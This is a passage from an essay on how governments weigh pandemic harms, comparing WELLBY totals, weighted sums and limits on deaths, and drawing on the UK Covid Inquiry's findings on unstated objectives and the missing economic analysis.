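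A common reply is that people accept small risks of death for small benefits all the time. Banning air travel would save people on the ground whom falling planes would kill, but hardly anyone wants a ban. The reply works well when the same people bear the risk and enjoy the benefit, since each could accept the bargain in advance, but it works less well for Covid-19. In the model by Ferranna and colleagues, an uncontrolled epidemic killed about 3% of people over 65 and 0.2% of younger people, while the young bore most of the cost of control.

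Kauppinen's alternative can rank policies in a circle, with each one losing to another when they are compared two at a time. This can happen because three months without a job may be serious enough to count against homelessness, and homelessness against death, but a job loss of that length does not count against death. Kauppinen mentions this problem and sets it aside. His method also depends on judgements about how many destitute people balance one death, which is the same kind of exchange rate he criticises others for using.

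The objection is convincing for very small losses, and Thoma notes some evidence that many people share it. It is a much weaker argument against totals in general, because lockdowns also caused serious harms such as poverty and lost schooling. An analyst can calculate the total with and without the small losses. If the ranking of policies stays the same, the government does not need to settle the philosophical argument. If the ranking changes, as it does for the date of ending the British lockdown, ministers should know that the case depends on adding up minor harms.

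### Is the total just another proxy?

A WELLBY total adds up survey answers about life satisfaction, which are a proxy for how well people's lives are going. Kimball points out that Britain's statistical office also asks people whether the things they do are worthwhile, and that someone may give a very low answer to one question and a middling answer to the other. Thoma adds that people care about freedom, education and their plans for life, which a measure of wellbeing can miss. Others care about the distribution of income or opportunity for its own sake, which weighting WELLBYs towards unhappy people does not capture.

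The measure also has practical problems. The main British survey of life satisfaction covers private households, so it largely misses people in care homes, where many of the deaths happened. The average can rise when dissatisfied people die, so analysts have to account for the lost years of life separately. If ministers' reputations depended on the score, they would have a reason to influence it, just as officials running Britain's testing programme had a reason to count posted kits as tests.

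Thoma's main concern is that ministers will find it hard to disagree with a single number if experts present it as the scientific answer, even though it depends on contested moral choices such as the neutral point and the weight given to the worst-off. Dolan, whose proposal she was criticising, wanted one agency to express the available evidence in WELLBYs and a separate commission, including members of advocacy groups, to make sure the method had wide support. This would help, but the commission would still have to choose a value for things on which people reasonably disagree.

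Defenders of totals can reply that every decision implies weights. A minister who refuses to put a price on a life-year but chooses the moderate policy in the invented country has acted as if a life-year were worth between $67,000 and $92,000. Stating the figure lets voters object to it. This is a reason to publish the weights, and the result under several plausible values for each, but not to treat any single total as correct.

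## Using several targets at once

If every measure leaves out something people care about, a government can pursue several at once. Esmonde and colleagues start from the view that policymakers had an ethical duty to do this during the pandemic, because the policies that prevented infections also did harm. But a government that agrees deaths, income, poverty and schooling all matter still doesn't know which policy to choose, because in the invented country the strict policy has the fewest deaths and the light one does best on the other three.

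### Weights and limits

One way to combine several aims is to multiply each harm by a weight and choose the policy with the smallest total:

minimise vD + Y + qP,

where D is deaths, Y is lost income in dollars and P is added poverty-years. The weights v and q are the dollar values of preventing one death and one poverty-year. Cost-benefit analysis is a weighted sum of this kind.

The other way is to pursue one outcome within limits on the rest:

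minimise Y, subject to D ≤ D* and H ≤ H*,

where H is peak demand for intensive care, and D* and H* are the highest values the government will tolerate. Hospital capacity is the most familiar limit. Ministers may find limits easier to defend in public, since they never have to say what a life is worth.

Kasis, Timotheou and colleagues (2021) used both methods on one model in *Optimal intervention strategies to mitigate the COVID-19 pandemic effects*. They gave deaths a range of weights and recorded the deaths and the cost of restrictions that resulted from each. From the resulting curve, they picked the least costly strategy that kept deaths below 1%, 0.1% or 0.01% of the population. Each limit corresponded to a weight, so setting a limit amounted to choosing a weight.

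The curve also shows that, without testing, keeping deaths to 0.1% of the population cost more than 90% as much as keeping them to 0.01%. In a country of 10 million, a government that chose the looser limit would accept 9,000 more deaths to save less than a tenth of the cost. With fast testing, meeting the 0.1% limit cost less than 10% of what the 0.01% limit cost without testing, so fast testing reduced the cost far more than relaxing the limit did.

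Setting a limit on deaths does not guarantee that a policy will stay within it, however. Kasis and colleagues tested the effect of misjudging how contagious or deadly the virus was, and found that these errors mattered more under stricter limits.

### The price behind a limit

Suppose the government of the invented country refuses to put a price on life. It minimises lost income, provided that Covid patients fit into intensive care and no more than 20,000 people die. It therefore chooses the moderate policy, which costs $8 billion more than the light policy and prevents 12,000 more deaths, or about $670,000 per death prevented. The strict policy would prevent a further 13,000 deaths for another $12 billion, or about $920,000 each. The government has accepted the first price and rejected the second, as would a government that openly valued preventing a death at $800,000.

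Both prices are far below the value of a statistical life in the United States, which is near $10 million. The invented country is poorer, so its people would probably pay less for safety, but that is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. The government could reply that moving to the strict policy does more than reduce income. It also adds 400,000 poverty-years and, with 1.5 million pupils, loses about 300,000 school years of learning. At $10 million per death prevented, the strict policy's extra benefit exceeds its extra cost in income by $118 billion. To cancel that, each added poverty-year and each lost school year would have to count as a loss of about $170,000, which is hard to believe in a country with an average income of $40,000. If the government instead valued each year of life at $300,000, the figure would fall to about $39,000, which many people would find reasonable. The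 government can therefore defend refusing the strict policy, but it needs an argument beyond the limit of 20,000 deaths.

Limits can also lead to choices that a weighted sum of deaths and income never would, whatever price is put on each death. Suppose the moderate policy cost $30 billion instead of $24 billion. Preventing the first 12,000 deaths would then cost about $1.2 million each, and preventing the next 13,000 only about $460,000 each. With a limit of 20,000 deaths, the government would still choose the moderate policy, paying $1.2 million per death prevented but refusing to pay $460,000. This could happen in practice, because moderately strict lockdowns cost the most income in the simulations by Adler and colleagues.

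### Different policies, same total

Weighted sums have a different weakness. Galante, Ravazzi and colleagues (2022), in *Planning interventions in a controlled pandemic*, modelled a planner who minimises

κ₁D/N + ∫[κ₂(T/N)⁴ + κ₃C]dt

over one year. Here N is the population, T is the number of patients in intensive care, C is the economic cost of restrictions, and the three κs are weights. The fourth power makes crowded intensive-care units disproportionately costly.

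They compared the plan that minimises this total with two simpler rules. One held new infections at 120,000 a day, and the other tightened restrictions as hospital and intensive-care beds filled. All three had about the same total cost. The optimal plan had the fewest deaths and the highest economic cost, the infection rule had the most deaths and the lowest economic cost, and the hospital rule was in between. Galante and colleagues concluded that the total is unappealing as the only guide, because it gives decision-makers no direct control over its parts.

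The same thing happens in the invented country if the government values preventing a death at $800,000.

| Invented outcomes, $ billion | Light | Moderate | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income lost | 16 | 24 | 36 |
| Deaths, at $800,000 each | 24 | 14.4 | 4 |
| Total | 40 | 38.4 | 40 |

The totals differ by about 4%, while deaths range from 5,000 to 30,000. Under the light policy, most of the harm falls on the people who die, mainly old people in a pandemic like Covid-19. Under the strict policy, nine tenths of the harm is lost income, and 750,000 people spend an extra year in poverty. When totals are this close, the choice is about who should bear the harm, and a government can make that choice honestly only if it publishes the separate harms as well as the total.

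A formula can also mislead people about a planner's priorities. With the weights that Galante and colleagues chose, the term for deaths was usually small compared with the term for economic cost, so the weight on intensive care mostly determined how many people died. Their optimal plan also dropped every restriction at the end of the year, because the calculation didn't include any deaths after that.

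### Aims that nobody stated

Modellers can use weights or limits only if they know what the government wants. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the second volume of her report, found that British advisers often did not. The government had not clearly stated its objectives or "red lines", which made the advisers conservative about which measures they modelled. John Edmunds, one of the modellers, told the Inquiry that he was unsure whether a lockdown was politically acceptable, so his group spent less time on it in early March 2020 than it should have. According to the Inquiry's summary, reposted in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), SAGE's participants did not model a lockdown until mid-March. In Wales, a government scientist who asked about the strategy at his first meeting was told only that it was to reduce harm.

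openDemocracy's *Government’s pandemic modellers ‘weren’t given key policy information’* reports similar evidence from Graham Medley, who chaired the modelling group SPI-M-O. He said the government had not told the group what it would count as a successful outcome, or even a "less worse" one. If nobody tells modellers, he said, "We have to make it up." They need some assumption because a forecast depends on what the government will do when infections rise.

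Advisers had an interest in blaming ministers for slow modelling, and poor data also delayed the response. But Edmunds criticised his own group's choices too, and the accounts agree. Things also improved once officials and modellers talked regularly. Cabinet Office staff began attending meetings of Medley's group around the start of 2021, and the group gathered that success meant avoiding another major surge over the next six months. It could then give usable advice, which was to lift restrictions slowly and in stages so that each step's effect could show up in the data before the next step.

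A clear aim can still do harm if it rules out options too early. According to Medley, Britain's plan before the pandemic was to let an epidemic pass in one wave. Modellers who followed that plan would have had no reason to study a lockdown. Governments should state the outcomes they want and the limits they will respect, and let advisers examine every policy that might achieve those outcomes within those limits.

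### Half of the trade-off

Britain had even less information about the economic effects. It had no economic equivalent of SAGE, so ministers relied on the Treasury. The Treasury's chief economic adviser, Clare Lombardelli, told the Inquiry that the Treasury had no estimate of the losses in jobs or output with or without a lockdown, because the virus, the measures and people's behaviour were all too uncertain. That is a fair reason to give a wide range but a poor reason to give no estimate, since the epidemic modellers faced much the same uncertainty.

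In September 2020 scientists proposed a short "circuit breaker" lockdown. A briefing for the Chancellor called it "catastrophic" and advised him to "push back strongly", but did not analyse the economic cost of going without it, so in effect it compared a lockdown with a normal year. In October Boris Johnson was still writing that he wanted "SERIOUS economic analysis". England entered a longer lockdown on 5 November, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry thinks an earlier circuit breaker might have shortened or prevented.

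Officials discussed an economic version of SAGE in June 2020, but dropped the idea because they thought the Treasury already had the expertise. The Economics Observatory's *How did Treasury policy-makers approach the economic response to Covid-19* notes that the Treasury also decided not to use models that combine the epidemic with the economy, and that its analysis was much less open than SAGE's. Lombardelli thought a single combined model was unworkable, but other witnesses told the Inquiry that one was possible. The government published SAGE's minutes but not the economic advice, so the public could see the evidence for only one side of the trade-off.

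Without stated aims, ministers tended to let the data they saw each morning set their priorities. From 26 March 2020, the Prime Minister's daily meetings were supposed to discuss only data on the government's Covid-19 dashboard. Hallett found that this skewed decisions in the early months, when ministers at times overlooked harms that were hard to count quickly, such as missed schooling and domestic abuse.

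### Listing harms without weighing them

Scotland and Wales published frameworks in April 2020. Scotland's named four harms: direct harm from Covid-19, other harm to health and care, harm to society, and harm to the economy. In practice, it worked much like a single target, because the Scottish Cabinet always put limiting the virus first. The Cabinet reasoned that the other harms would be shorter if infections were low. That reasoning has some support, since early action can reduce both deaths and economic damage. But Hallett found that such a strong priority discouraged ministers from asking whether some measures would balance the harms better.

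The Welsh framework included indicators that would prompt ministers to consider new restrictions, but ministers did not follow it quickly. The Welsh Government received advice on 5 October 2020 that it needed further restrictions, and did not begin its two-week "firebreak" until 23 October.

Hallett nevertheless wants every British government to have such a framework. Ministers would announce their objectives and review them often, and the framework would set out possible responses and their likely social and economic consequences over the short, medium and long term. She suggests principles that might guide it, including fairness, proportionality and protecting the most vulnerable. These can conflict, and she leaves governments to decide which should take priority.

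The UK Government (2026) replied to the Inquiry on 25 March. It set out a default structure of two Cabinet committees, one for strategy and one for operations, supported by a central taskforce. It also promised to study the wider effects of restrictions and prepare a set of policy options. It declined to make assessments of how decisions affect children's rights a legal requirement, arguing that they might become a "mechanical recitation of points". The reply deals mainly with the Inquiry's 19 formal recommendations, which did not include setting clear objectives. That was one of the Inquiry's ten "lessons", and the government said only that it had passed such findings to policy teams. The reply is therefore much clearer about who would take decisions in the next pandemic than about what they would be trying to achieve.

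### Delay and excuses

Having several targets can slow a government down, because ministers may argue about the value of schooling while infections multiply. They can reduce the delay by having most of that argument beforehand and agreeing on a short list of responses. Kasis and colleagues found that a government limited to four levels of restriction and six changes between them had costs less than 1% higher than one that could adjust its measures continuously. A simple plan agreed in advance would therefore do almost as well as a more flexible one, as long as the government can revise it when it learns more about the virus.

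A more serious problem is that a government with several targets can justify almost any decision afterwards. One adviser interviewed by Esmonde and colleagues said the governor of a state without a lockdown had tried to protect people while avoiding lasting economic damage. Another interviewee from the same state said nobody had weighed the trade-offs, because everyone assumed the economy came first. If the governor never said how much weight each target had, voters cannot tell which account is right.

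The interviewees gave four reasons for policy changes: officials came to see a policy's harms as less acceptable, they learned more about the virus, they gained new tools such as vaccines, or the public's attitude changed what was feasible. Only the first is a change in how officials weighed one harm against another. A government that publishes its weights or limits, with a date, can still change its values, but it has to do so openly, and people can see whether its values have changed or only its view of the facts.

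These benefits seem to outweigh the drawbacks, provided the government does the work before an emergency. A single target lets officials act quickly and makes the result easy for voters to judge, but the harms it leaves out may go unnoticed for months. Britain's unstated mixture of targets in 2020 had the problems of both approaches, since advisers lacked a clear aim and ministers lacked a full account of the harms.

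### Who should choose the weights

Experts can estimate how many deaths a policy would prevent, but they have no special authority to say how many poverty-years preventing those deaths is worth. Norheim and colleagues argued in *Nature Medicine* in 2021 for open and inclusive decisions about pandemic trade-offs, partly because people are more likely to accept burdens they had a say in.

Panels of citizens have advised on health policy before. In 2002 NICE, which decides which treatments the health service in England should fund, set up a Citizens Council of 30 members of the public. The council largely said no when asked whether the health service should value health more highly at some ages than at others. France convened 35 citizens, drawn by lot, to advise on its vaccination campaign in early 2021, so a panel can also operate during a pandemic.

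A panel on pandemic policy would probably do better choosing between concrete policies than putting a price on a life. Its members could see how policies like the invented country's three would affect different groups, then say which they would choose. Researchers could work out the range of weights that fits their answers and publish it, including the disagreements. Ministers would still decide, and could depart from that range if they explained why.

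A small panel may not represent the public, and its answers will depend on how organisers describe the options. People may also judge differently in a year without a pandemic than after months of restrictions. Esmonde and colleagues' interviewees recalled that the public accepted strict measures at first but lost patience as the pandemic continued. A government could reconvene the panel every few months during a pandemic, with updated estimates, and publish any change in its answers.
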